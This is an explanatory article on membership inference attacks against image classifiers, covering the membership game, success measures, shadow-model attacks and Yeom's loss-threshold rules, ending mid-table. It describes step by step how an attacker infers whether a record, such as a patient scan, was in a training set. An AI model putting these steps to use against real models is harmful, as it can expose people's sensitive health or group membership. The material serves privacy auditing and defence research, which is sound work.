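# The loss-threshold membership inference attack on image classifiers: how it works and why later attacks are measured against it

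## What a membership inference attack tries to find out, and how its success is measured

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a particular example, such as a chest X-ray, tries to determine whether it was used to train a machine learning model. An example from the training set is called a member, any other example is a non-member, and the model under attack is the target model. Most published attacks are on neural network classifiers, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, and many of the standard test datasets consist of images.

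### The classifier, its loss and the generalization gap

An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class it can predict. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes returns ten numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and its prediction is the class with the highest number. The last layer of the network first produces a raw score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

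To train such a network, developers need a number for how bad a prediction is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class:

loss = −ln(probability of the true class)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "dog" for a picture of a dog, the loss is about 0.01. If it assigns only 0.10, the loss is about 2.30. The loss is 0 when the right answer gets a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The loss doesn't depend on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong classes.

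Training lowers this loss on the training set. Developers want a low expected loss on all the images the model will ever be given, but they cannot compute it because they do not know the true distribution of those images. They therefore minimise the average loss over the examples they have, as Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of training images, calculates a small change to each of the network's weights that would lower the loss on that batch, makes the changes and moves on to the next batch. Only training images therefore influence the weights directly.

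*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) notes that any sufficiently large network can reach 100% accuracy on its own training images, and that the hard part is doing well on new ones. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data from the same source, and a model with a large gap is called overfitted. Carlini and colleagues trained a standard image network on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with the usual precautions against overfitting. It classified 92% of new pictures correctly, 8 points less than on its training set. The gap can be much wider. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a simple network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, classified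 48% of its training images correctly and 18% of new ones.

These gaps are in accuracy, but one can also state the gap in loss. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) define it in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* as the expected loss on a fresh example minus the expected loss on a training example, averaged over all the training sets the developers might have drawn.

### Why membership can be sensitive

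Learning that someone's record was in a training set can harm them when everyone in the set shares a sensitive trait. Nobody is harmed if an attacker learns that a photograph of a frog was in CIFAR-10. But suppose a hospital trains a model on scans of patients who all have the same disease, in order to predict which treatment will help them. Anyone who can establish that a neighbour's scan was in the training set learns that the neighbour has the disease. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, make the same distinction: membership may be harmless for a model trained on the general population, but for a narrow cohort it directly reveals medical information. Their example is an existing model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against cancer, so every member is a cancer patient. Membership can be sensitive even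 if the record itself is not. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, give the examples of addiction treatment programmes and mental health studies, where people may want to keep their participation secret, although they dispute that the attacks are much of a threat in practice.

Membership inference concerns what a model reveals about its training examples beyond what any useful model reveals about people in general. It therefore concerns the extra risk a person takes by letting someone train on their data. To illustrate what a model reveals about people in general, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical model that has found a strong correlation between a visible trait and a genetic predisposition to some disease. The correlation allows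 inferences about everyone with the trait, including people whose data the developers never had, and no developer can prevent that without making the model useless.

The idea came from genetics. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) detected a known person's DNA in a mixture where it made up less than 0.1% of the total, and pointed out that a genetic study's published summary statistics could reveal its participants in the same way. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, responded by closing public access to such statistics (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009, *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*). The NIH did not restore access for most of its studies until 2018. That year, *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018) reported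 no known case of anyone using the method to match a participant to a study, outside research on the method itself.

### The membership game

Researchers need a common test to compare attacks. Yeom and colleagues described it as a game between an attacker and a challenger who trains the model, and Carlini and colleagues use a similar version. A round goes as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some source of labelled images and trains the target model on it.
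2. The challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
3. If the coin lands heads, the challenger picks a random image from the training set. If it lands tails, the challenger draws a fresh image from the same source.
4. The challenger hands the image and its true label to the attacker, who may now query the model.
5. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member" and wins the round if the guess matches the coin.

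Members and non-members come from the same source. Yeom and colleagues show that the image alone then gives no information about which it is, so the two remain equally likely until the attacker consults the model. Any success rate above one half therefore reflects information leaked by the model. If the non-members came from a different hospital, an attacker might succeed by recognising the scanner. Knolle and colleagues tested two public chest X-ray models, using each model's images as the other's non-members. They warn that the results are not directly comparable with those from a random split, but they expect a real attacker to face such a mixture.

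The two versions of the game differ slightly. In Yeom and colleagues' version, a "fresh" image might happen to be the same as a training image, and the attacker gets no credit for recognising it. Carlini and colleagues rule out this overlap, which almost never happens with realistic data.

Training a new model for every round would take far too much computation, so experimenters usually train a single target model on a random half of a dataset, keep the other half as non-members, and collect the attacker's guesses on all the images. The CIFAR-10 experiment of Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members. The attacker in such experiments is often a researcher or developer who wants to know how much a model leaks.

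The difficulty of the game depends on what the attacker is allowed to see in step 4. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs to the model and read the class probabilities but cannot see the weights. Ordinary users of a model behind a web interface have this kind of access. In an example from Knolle and colleagues, a user submits a chest X-ray and is told there is a 78% chance of pneumonia. Shokri and colleagues had in mind commercial services on which Google or Amazon trained a model for a customer without disclosing even the type of model. An attacker with white-box access can also see the weights and the network's internal computations.

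For any one image, the black-box attacker has the image, its true label and the model's list of class probabilities, which are enough to compute the loss. Assuming that the attacker knows the label is significant, because someone who has a scan but not its diagnosis cannot do the calculation. In many studies, the attacker also has further help, most often other images from the same source or knowledge of how the developers trained the target model. In some others, the attacker sees only the predicted class.

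### Measures of success

Measures of an attack's success are based on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR), which some papers call recall, is the share of members that the attacker calls members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. If an attacker faces 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and answers "member" for 700 of the members and 500 of the non-members, the TPR is 0.70 and the FPR is 0.50.

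Yeom and colleagues summarise the two in the membership advantage:

advantage = TPR − FPR

In the example, the advantage is 0.20. An attacker who calls every image a member has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 1, so their advantage is 0. An attacker who guesses by tossing a coin also has an advantage of 0, and a perfect attacker has an advantage of 1.

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members, and 50% is chance. It contains the same information as the advantage. Half of the images are members, of which the attacker gets a share TPR right, and half are non-members, of which the attacker gets a share 1 − FPR right. So

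balanced accuracy = ½·TPR + ½·(1 − FPR) = (1 + advantage) / 2

and the attacker in the example, with an advantage of 0.20, is right 60% of the time. The equal numbers are essential here. In a pool with one member per hundred images, anyone who always answers "non-member" is right 99% of the time and has found nobody.

Someone who means to act on the guesses will care more about precision, the share of the images called members that really are members. It depends on how common members are among all the images the attacker might test. Call that share *p*, the membership prior. Members whom the attacker correctly flags then make up a fraction *p*·TPR of the pool, and non-members whom the attacker flags by mistake make up (1 − *p*)·FPR, which gives

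precision = *p*·TPR / (*p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)·FPR)

The attacker in the example has a precision of 58% when there are equal numbers of members and non-members. With the same true-positive and false-positive rates, its precision falls to 13% if one image in ten is a member, and to 1.4% if one in a hundred is.

Jayaraman and colleagues argue that low priors are the normal case wherever membership is worth hiding. In their epidemic example, the members are patients admitted to a hospital with symptoms, and the non-members are the rest of the city. They therefore replace the fair coin in the game with one that lands heads with probability *p*. They also give a case in which advantage is high but precision is much lower. There are 100 non-members for every member, and the attacker catches about 99% of the members while wrongly flagging 1% of the non-members. The advantage is 0.98, but the attacker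 flags about as many non-members as members, so the precision is only about one half.

This is because advantage depends on the difference between the TPR and the FPR, while precision, at a given prior, depends on their ratio. Jebreel and colleagues consider a prior of 10% realistic, if anything generous to the attacker, and call an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95%. By the formula, that requires a TPR at least 171 times as high as the FPR.

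Most attacks give each image a score and answer "member" when the score passes a cut-off, so each cut-off has its own TPR and FPR. A stricter cut-off can lower both rates but never raise them. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible cut-off. Random guessing gives the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the curve's height above the diagonal at any point is the advantage at that cut-off. Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member.

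Carlini and colleagues prefer the ROC curve to precision because it does not depend on the prior, the share of members in the population, which is often unknown. They want attacks judged at the far left end of the curve, where false positives are rare. All of these figures are normally averages over many images, and an average can look harmless while a few patients are badly exposed. Knolle and colleagues therefore compute the area under the ROC curve separately for each patient record, using 200 target models, half of which had the record in their training set.

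Differential privacy, a property of a randomised training procedure, limits in advance how well any attacker can do. It requires that, for any two training sets that differ in one example and any set of possible outcomes, the probability that training ends in that set of outcomes is at most *e*^ε times as high with one training set as with the other. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less any single example can affect the outcome. A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small probability δ to this bound.

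Developers usually obtain the guarantee by adding random noise during training, which somewhat reduces accuracy. Yeom and colleagues prove that no attacker can have an advantage above *e*^ε − 1 against a model trained this way. For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.105, or a balanced accuracy of roughly 55%. For ε = 1, the limit is 1.72, which has no effect because an advantage can never exceed 1. A tighter bound by Jayaraman and colleagues still allows an advantage of about 0.46 for ε = 1. Values of ε can be far larger in practice. NIST cites the 2020 US census release, which had an ε of 19.61. At that level, even the tighter bound allows an almost perfect attack.

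## 2016 to 2018: shadow models and an attack that learns to recognise members

An attacker in the membership game can read the target's class probabilities for an image, but does not know what those probabilities usually look like for a member. Shokri and colleagues addressed this in the first membership inference attack on machine learning models, posted in 2016 and published in 2017. Their attacker trains shadow models to imitate the target. The attacker chooses the training images for these models, so they know which images are members and can study how the outputs on members differ from the outputs on other images. If the shadow models imitate the target well enough, the same differences should appear in the target's outputs.

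### The attack step by step

1. The attacker collects or synthesises labelled images that resemble the target's training data.
2. The attacker trains a number of shadow models, each on its own random selection of these images, and as far as possible in the way the developers trained the target.
3. The attacker runs each shadow model on its own training images and on an equal number of images held out from its training. The attacker records the class probabilities, and labels them "in" for the training images and "out" for the rest.
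4. The attacker sorts these records by the true class of the image and, for each class, trains an attack classifier to tell "in" from "out".
5. To test an image, the attacker sends it to the target once and passes the resulting probabilities to the attack classifier for the image's true class. The attack classifier returns a probability that the image is a member.

The attack uses a separate classifier for each class because the target's outputs depend heavily on the true class. A network may assign most trucks a probability near 1 but often divide the probability for a cat between "cat" and "dog", so 0.8 for the right answer could be ordinary for a cat and unusually low for a truck. Against a CIFAR-100 model, the attacker therefore trains 100 attack classifiers. These can be of any type, since separating "in" from "out" is an ordinary two-class problem. Shokri and colleagues mostly used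 small neural networks with one hidden layer of 64 units.

The attacker must either know the target's architecture and training algorithm or have access to the service that trained it. With access to the service, the attacker can upload data and have it train shadow models the same way. The shadow models' training sets may overlap with one another, but Shokri and colleagues kept them disjoint from the target's training set. They regard this as the worst case for the attacker, who would do better if the shadow data included some of the target's members. They also expected that using more shadow models would make the attack more accurate but take more resources.

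The attacker also needs data similar to the target's training data. Shokri and colleagues tested several substitutes, all on tabular records, for an attacker who has no clean sample from the same source. One was real data with errors in it. Against a model trained on people's location histories, the attack's precision was 0.68 with clean shadow data, 0.67 when they replaced 10% of the features with random values, and 0.61 when they replaced 20%.

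An attacker without real data could also generate shadow data by querying the target. The attacker starts from a random record, changes some features at random, and keeps the change if the target's probability for a chosen class does not fall. After repeated failures, the attacker changes fewer features at a time. Once the target puts the record in the chosen class with enough confidence, the record can go into the shadow data. Shokri and colleagues tested this on shopping records with 600 yes-or-no features each. With synthetic instead of real data, the attack's precision fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.90, but its recall fell from 0.99 to 0.53. Each synthetic record took 156 queries on average, so generating 30,000 of them took about 4.7 million queries.

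They warn that this search may fail when the inputs are high-resolution images and the task is complex, because the attacker cannot efficiently explore so large a space. Even a tiny CIFAR picture has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. In their image experiments, they gave the attacker real pictures from the same dataset as the target's training images. Anyone attacking an image classifier probably has to find real images too.

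### Results on images

The CIFAR targets were small convolutional networks, the standard type for images, with two convolutional layers. Shokri and colleagues varied the number of training images, used 100 shadow models, and tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members. Precision differed from class to class, so they report the median:

| CIFAR-10 training images | Median precision | CIFAR-100 training images | Median precision |
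|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.78 | 4,600 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.74 | 10,520 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 19,920 | 0.98 |
| 15,000 | 0.71 | 29,540 | 0.97 |

Recall was close to 1 throughout, so the attack found almost every member. On CIFAR-10 its precision was 71%, which at that recall means it also flagged about 40% of non-members. If only one image in ten were a member, precision would fall to about 21%. For CIFAR-100, Jebreel and colleagues calculate that precision would fall from 97% to 78%.

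These targets were also poor classifiers. Those with the largest training sets classified only 60% of new CIFAR-10 images and 20% of new CIFAR-100 images correctly, which Shokri and colleagues took as a sign of heavy overfitting. Jebreel and colleagues put the best published accuracies on these datasets at 99.5% and 96.1%. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the attack would do against an image classifier that someone would want to use. The attack's precision was 0.52, barely better than guessing, against a Google-trained model of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) that classified 98% of its training images and 93% of new ones correctly.

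The attack may have been more precise on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 partly because CIFAR-100 has more classes. With 200 to 250 training images per class on both, median precision was 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and 0.78 on CIFAR-10. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to remember more about its training data and gives the attacker more numbers to work with. But the CIFAR-100 model was also more overfitted, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of overfitting.

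The generalization gap in accuracy does not fully determine how much a model leaks. Shokri and colleagues had Google and Amazon train models on the same shopping records. The attack's median precision was 0.94 against the Google model, which had a gap of 34 percentage points, but only 0.84 against an Amazon model with a gap of 50 points. They concluded that a model's type and structure also matter.

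### ML-Leaks: how much of this the attacker needs

Training 100 shadow models takes a lot of computation, and an attacker may not know the architecture or the source of the data. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2019; first posted in 2018) removed these requirements one after another. It simplified all three parts of a membership inference attack that Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*: what the attack takes from the model's output, what extra data or models it requires, and how it reaches a decision.

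The first version uses one shadow model and one attack classifier. The attacker keeps only the three highest class probabilities, sorted from high to low. Sorting removes the link between each probability and its class, so the same attack classifier works for every class and the attacker no longer needs the image's true label. Salem and colleagues divided each dataset into four equal parts, for the members and non-members of the shadow model and of the target. On CIFAR-100, the attack had a precision and a recall of 0.95. Shokri's method, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack classifiers, had the same precision and a recall of 0.94. On four tabular datasets, going from one shadow model to ten made no significant difference, contrary to what Shokri and colleagues had expected.

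The shadow model did not have to be an exact copy of the target either. On shopping records, the attack had a precision of 0.89 when the shadow network matched the target. Halving the shadow network's hidden units, batch size and regularisation lowered this to 0.86, and doubling them lowered it to 0.82. Using a different kind of shadow model, such as a random forest (a collection of decision trees) instead of a neural network, gave disappointing results. Salem and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of model on the same data and pooled their outputs to train the attack classifier. Against a neural network, this worked about as well as knowing the target's type.

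Salem and colleagues then dropped the requirement for similar data. With a shadow model trained on newsgroup posts, the attack on a CIFAR-100 image classifier still had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. A model that sorts text into 20 topics does not usefully imitate an image classifier, so the attack must have relied on something general about how overfitted models respond to their training examples. When they plotted the three highest probabilities for these two datasets, the members of both clustered together, apart from the non-members. For other pairs, such as handwritten digits and shopping records in ten classes, they found no clear clusters, and the attack did not transfer well.

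In the last version, the attacker takes the highest probability in the target's output and answers "member" if it exceeds a threshold, with no shadow model or attack classifier. This relies on a model's tendency to be more confident about examples it was trained on. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.8 on several datasets. Using the standard deviation of the probabilities instead worked almost as well, as did using their entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes.

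To set the threshold without any known members, Salem and colleagues sent the target 1,000 images of random noise and assumed that its outputs would resemble those for non-members. They set the threshold so that 10% of the noise images exceeded it. This worked well on CIFAR-100, where the highest probabilities for noise and for real non-members had similar distributions, but not on every dataset. No fixed threshold, such as 0.5, worked on all of them. This version was only slightly worse overall than the other two, mainly in precision.

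The CIFAR-100 results again come from an extremely overfitted target, which classified 22% of new images correctly, 78 percentage points below its accuracy on training images. Salem and colleagues also trained the target with dropout, a standard precaution against overfitting that randomly removes connections during training. This lowered the precision of the one-shadow-model attack from 0.95 to 0.61, and lowered the target's accuracy on new images by only one point. *ML-Leaks* thus made the attack much easier to run, but it did not show that the attack works on well-trained image classifiers.

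### What the attack classifier picks up

If a threshold on one number does nearly as well as a trained classifier, the classifier may be doing little more than applying such a threshold. Shokri and colleagues had observed that, where their attack succeeded, the target model was more accurate and less uncertain on members than on non-members, and an attacker can measure both accuracy and uncertainty directly.

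Shokri and colleagues also tested possible defences on shopping records in 100 classes, and the results suggest that most of the useful information is in the highest probabilities. The attack was right 92% of the time, whether the target returned all 100 probabilities or only the three highest. Its accuracy fell to 89% with only the highest probability, and to 66% with only the name of the predicted class. With only the class name, it flagged 99% of members and about two thirds of non-members as members. The target classified 66% of new records correctly, so if it had also fitted nearly all its training records, calling a record a member whenever the prediction was correct would have given much the same result. Shokri and colleagues did not test this simple rule. They attribute the attack's result to the target assigning misclassified members and misclassified non-members to different wrong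 classes.

A trained attack classifier can also do worse than a simple rule. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, point out that the classifier's success depends on choices such as its number of layers and learning rate, and that bad choices make the target model look safer than it is. They re-examined MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to a model's outputs to mislead attack classifiers. Its developers had reported an attack accuracy of 50.3% on hospital records, which is practically chance. Song and Mittal reached 74.2% by applying thresholds to simple statistics, using shadow models to set the thresholds.

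Researchers still use learned attacks. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026), for example, includes Shokri's method, with four shadow models, as a reference for an attack that exploits a device's power consumption. In *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Fu, Li and Wang (2026) compared learned attacks with simple thresholds on a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. An attack classifier given only the true class's probability was right 85.2% of the time, as was a threshold on a modified entropy that uses the true label. Among the attacks that do not use the true label, the *ML-Leaks* classifier was right 68.1% of the time and a threshold on ordinary entropy 77.5%. In another of their tests, the *ML-Leaks* classifier did better than the ordinary entropy threshold, at 71.4% against 64.6%, but both attacks that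 use the true label again did better than either, at about 77%.

Knowing the true label thus seems to matter more than training a classifier. The simple rule in *ML-Leaks* did not use the true label, so it would mistake a non-member for a member if the target model confidently misclassified it. Shokri's attack classifiers had the true label and the probabilities for every class, and could in principle find patterns that no single number captures. But Shokri and colleagues compared their attack only with random guessing, so their results do not show whether a learned classifier detects anything that a simple rule using the true label would miss.

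## 2017 and 2018: the loss-threshold attack

In a paper posted in 2017 and published in 2018, Yeom and colleagues compared Shokri's results with those of a rule that needs neither shadow models nor an attack classifier. The work on shadow models had not included this comparison. The rule classifies an example as a member if the target model's loss on the true label is below the average loss on the training set. This was the original form of the loss-threshold attack, and it did almost as well as Shokri's attack.

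The paper also contains two other rules, and later work cites all three as "Yeom":

| Rule | Answer | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded-loss rule | "Non-member" with probability loss/B | An upper limit B on the loss |
| Likelihood rule | Whichever of "member" and "non-member" makes the observed error more likely | How errors are distributed for members and for new examples |
| Average-loss rule | "Member" if the loss is below the average training loss | The average training loss |

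*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) cites Yeom for a special case of the bounded-loss rule. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) uses "Yeom" for a threshold based on known loss distributions, and treats the average-loss rule as a weaker variant. Readers who find a row marked "Yeom" in a results table therefore have to check which rule produced it.

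### The bounded-loss rule and the gap attack

Suppose the loss never exceeds some constant B. The attacker queries the model, computes the loss on the image, and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. The answer is therefore always "member" when the loss is 0, and either answer is equally likely when the loss is half of B.

Yeom and colleagues prove that the membership advantage of this rule equals the generalization gap in loss, divided by B. The probability of answering "non-member" is proportional to the loss, so its average over many images is proportional to their average loss. This gives

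TPR = 1 − (expected loss on a training image) / B

FPR = 1 − (expected loss on a fresh image) / B

and, subtracting the second line from the first,

advantage = (expected loss on a fresh image − expected loss on a training image) / B = generalization gap / B

The proof does not depend on the type of model or the shape of the loss distribution. Any model with a positive gap in a bounded loss therefore gives an attacker some advantage, and in this sense overfitting is sufficient for membership inference.

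The rule does not apply directly to cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. An attacker could cap the loss, but a high cap means a large B and a small advantage. The natural bounded loss for a classifier is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the model classifies the image correctly and 1 otherwise. B is then 1, and the attacker's answer is no longer random. The attacker calls an image a member if the model classifies it correctly and a non-member otherwise.

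Choquette-Choo and colleagues named this the gap attack, because its success depends only on the gap in accuracy. It is right about the members that the model classifies correctly and the non-members that the model misclassifies, so

balanced accuracy = ½ + ½·(training accuracy − test accuracy)

where test accuracy means accuracy on new images. The CIFAR-10 network of Carlini and colleagues, which was right on all its training images and on 92% of new ones, would give the gap attack an advantage of 0.08 and a balanced accuracy of 54%. The attack would catch every member, but would also call 92% of non-members members. Against the CIFAR-100 network of Jayaraman and colleagues, with accuracies of 48% and 18%, it would be right 65% of the time.

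The better a model classifies new images, the more non-members the gap attack mistakes for members. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021) therefore describes it as a measure of the generalization gap rather than a reliable form of membership inference. The attack is useful because it needs only the true label and the predicted class, so it works even when the target reveals no probabilities. Choquette-Choo and colleagues use it as a baseline to measure how much membership information other attacks extract beyond what the accuracy gap reveals. They note that an attacker who sees only predicted classes must send additional queries to outperform it.

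For the same reason, the gap attack is a useful check on defences. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2020) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* that hiding or blurring the class probabilities cannot protect a model against it, since the predicted class stays the same. *A Cautionary Tale* (2023) repeats a recommendation that researchers test every proposed defence against the gap attack. The gap attack also remains a standard baseline for attacks that use only the predicted class, including the one in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025), where the inputs are graphs instead of images.

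### The likelihood rule

The gap attack does not use the model's confidence. An attacker who knows how the model's errors are distributed can also use the size of its error on an example. Under the likelihood rule, the attacker checks whether an error of that size is more common among members or among new examples.

Yeom and colleagues work this out for regression models, which predict a number, such as the dose of a drug, instead of a class. The error is the true value minus the predicted one. They assume that errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation σ_S on the training set and σ_D on new data. If the model overfits, σ_D is larger than σ_S. The bell curve for members is then taller and narrower than the curve for non-members, and the two cross at equal distances on either side of zero. Between the crossing points an error is more likely to come from a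 member, so the attacker answers "member" if the size of the error is below

σ_D · √(2 ln *r* / (*r*² − 1)), where *r* = σ_D / σ_S

Regression models normally use the squared error as their loss, so this is also a threshold on the loss. The TPR is the share of members whose errors fall between the crossing points, and the FPR is the same share for non-members. The error function, erf, gives these shares for a normal distribution: a fraction erf(*x*/√2) of the values lie within *x* standard deviations of the mean. The result is

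advantage = erf(*r*·√(ln *r* / (*r*² − 1))) − erf(√(ln *r* / (*r*² − 1)))

If errors are spread twice as widely on new data as on training data, *r* is 2 and the square root is about 0.481. The advantage is then erf(0.961) − erf(0.481), or about 0.826 − 0.503 = 0.32. The attacker therefore finds 83% of members and wrongly flags 50% of non-members. The advantage is zero when the two spreads are equal, and approaches 1 as their ratio grows.

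Developers often publish only one standard error, so the attacker may not know how σ_D compares with σ_S. Yeom and colleagues suggest assuming that the model does not overfit badly and that the two are nearly equal. The crossing points then approach ±σ_S, and the attacker uses σ_S as the threshold. If σ_D is actually twice σ_S, using this threshold lowers the attacker's advantage only from 0.32 to 0.30.

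This simplified rule leads to the attack on neural networks. When errors average zero, σ_S² is the average squared error on the training set, so an error is smaller in magnitude than σ_S exactly when its squared-error loss is below the average training loss.

Yeom and colleagues tested both versions on linear models and decision trees, using data on gene expression in rats, doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and film ratings. When the attacker knew both standard errors, the results agreed with the formula. When the attacker knew only σ_S, the attack did much better than the theory predicted, and sometimes better than with both, because far more training errors were at or near zero than in a normal distribution. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the paper, plots the errors of an overfitted decision tree. Drawn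 in full, the bar at zero would be almost ten times as tall as the graph.

### The average-loss rule on eight images

Against an image classifier, the average-loss rule works as follows.

1. The attacker obtains the target's average training loss, from a publication or by estimating it.
2. The attacker sends the image to the target once and computes the loss from the probability of the true class.
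3. If the loss is below the average training loss, the attacker answers "member", and otherwise "non-member".

The formula for normal errors does not cover cross-entropy loss. Yeom and colleagues reasoned only that a threshold might also work on this loss, which is continuous and never negative, and then tested the idea.

An invented example with four members and four non-members shows what the rule does:

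| Image | Probability of true class | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | Member |
| Member 2 | 0.99 | 0.010 | Member |
| Member 3 | 0.98 | 0.020 | Member |
| Member 4 | 0.60 | 0.511 | Non-member |
| Non-member 1 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | Member |
| Non-member 2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | Member |
| Non-member 3 | 0.55 | 0.598 | Non-member |
| Non-member 4 | 0.10 | 2.303 | Non-member |

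If the four members are the whole training set, the average training loss is about 0.136, which corresponds to a true-class probability of 0.873. Three of the four members have a lower loss, so the TPR is 0.75. Two of the four non-members also have a lower loss, so the FPR is 0.50 and the advantage is 0.25. Of the five images that the attacker calls members, three are members, so the precision is 0.60.

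The gap attack has the same advantage on these images. If the model sorts images into ten classes, it classifies all the members and three of the non-members correctly, because it always predicts a class with a probability above one half. The TPR is 1, the FPR is 0.75, and the precision is 4/7, or 0.57. The bounded-loss rule with cross-entropy capped at 10 would do much worse. The average loss is 0.752 on the non-members and 0.136 on the members, and the rule's advantage is a tenth of the difference, or about 0.06.

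A threshold of 0.05 would work better here than the average training loss. It would find the same three members but flag only one non-member, for an advantage of 0.50. Later researchers looked for better ways to set the threshold. However, the first non-member has the lowest loss of all eight images, so any threshold that flags a member also flags this image, which is a serious weakness when false accusations must be rare.

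Although the cut-off is an average, well over half of the members fall below it because losses are heavily skewed. Training drives most members' losses close to 0, the lowest possible value, but a few difficult images keep a large loss and pull the average above nearly all the others. In the example, the member with a probability of 0.60 accounts for 94% of the total training loss. Even with normally distributed errors, 68% of members have a squared error below the average. In the image classifiers that Yeom and colleagues attacked, more than 99% of members had a loss below the average.

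The skew puts the average well above the loss of a typical member, so many non-members that the model classifies with confidence also have losses below the average. The rule therefore tends to find almost every member but also to misidentify many non-members as members.

### Results on image classifiers

The target models were small convolutional networks in the style of VGG, a widely used family of image classifiers. Each had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the output. Yeom and colleagues varied the number of filters in the first layers from 1 to 128 to change how much the networks overfitted. They drew 17,500 images from MNIST and 15,000 from each of the CIFAR datasets, and split them randomly into equal training and test sets, so each CIFAR network had 7,500 members.

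For the comparison with Shokri and colleagues, they used networks of a matching size. Recall was above 0.99 for both attacks on all three datasets, so the difference lies in precision:

| Dataset | Precision, average-loss rule | Precision, Shokri's attack | Balanced accuracy, average-loss rule (calculated) | Balanced accuracy, Shokri's attack (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 | 51% | 53% |
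| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 78% | 80% to 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 | 92% | about 99% |

The last two columns are a calculation from the precisions, not figures from the paper. With equal numbers of members and non-members, precision is TPR / (TPR + FPR), which can be turned round to give

FPR = TPR · (1 − precision) / precision

If the recall (TPR) is 0.99, the average-loss rule has an FPR of 0.99 × 0.306 / 0.694 = 0.44 on CIFAR-10. It correctly classifies 99% of members and 56% of non-members, an average of 78%. The same calculation gives an FPR of 0.14 on CIFAR-100 and 0.97 on MNIST, where the attack classifies nearly every example as a member.

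Yeom and colleagues describe their attack as only slightly less precise than Shokri's, which is fair for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, however, the average-loss rule wrongly flags about one in seven non-members as members, while Shokri's attack wrongly flags at most about one in a hundred. The two attacks were also tested on different networks, since Yeom and colleagues trained their own targets and took Shokri's figures from the earlier paper.

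These precisions are easy to mistake for accuracies. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) lists 69.4% as the accuracy on CIFAR-10 of Yeom's "0-1" attack, its name for the gap attack, but the number appears to be the precision of the average-loss rule. The paper reports an accuracy of 77.1% for its own loss threshold, which looks like an improvement of almost eight points. Yeom's result is about 78% when converted to an accuracy, so the improvement disappears, although the networks were again different.

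Li and colleagues later ran the attacks on the same targets. They trained five types of network on each CIFAR dataset and one on MNIST, with 10,000 training images each, and used 50 shadow models. They define advantage as accuracy minus one half, which is half of TPR minus FPR, so the table converts their results to balanced accuracy:

| Dataset | Training minus test accuracy | Gap attack | Average-loss rule | Shokri's attack |
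|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.8 points | 51.0% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.8 points | 61.2% | 65.6% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.8 points | 80.8% | 83.1% | 79.9% |

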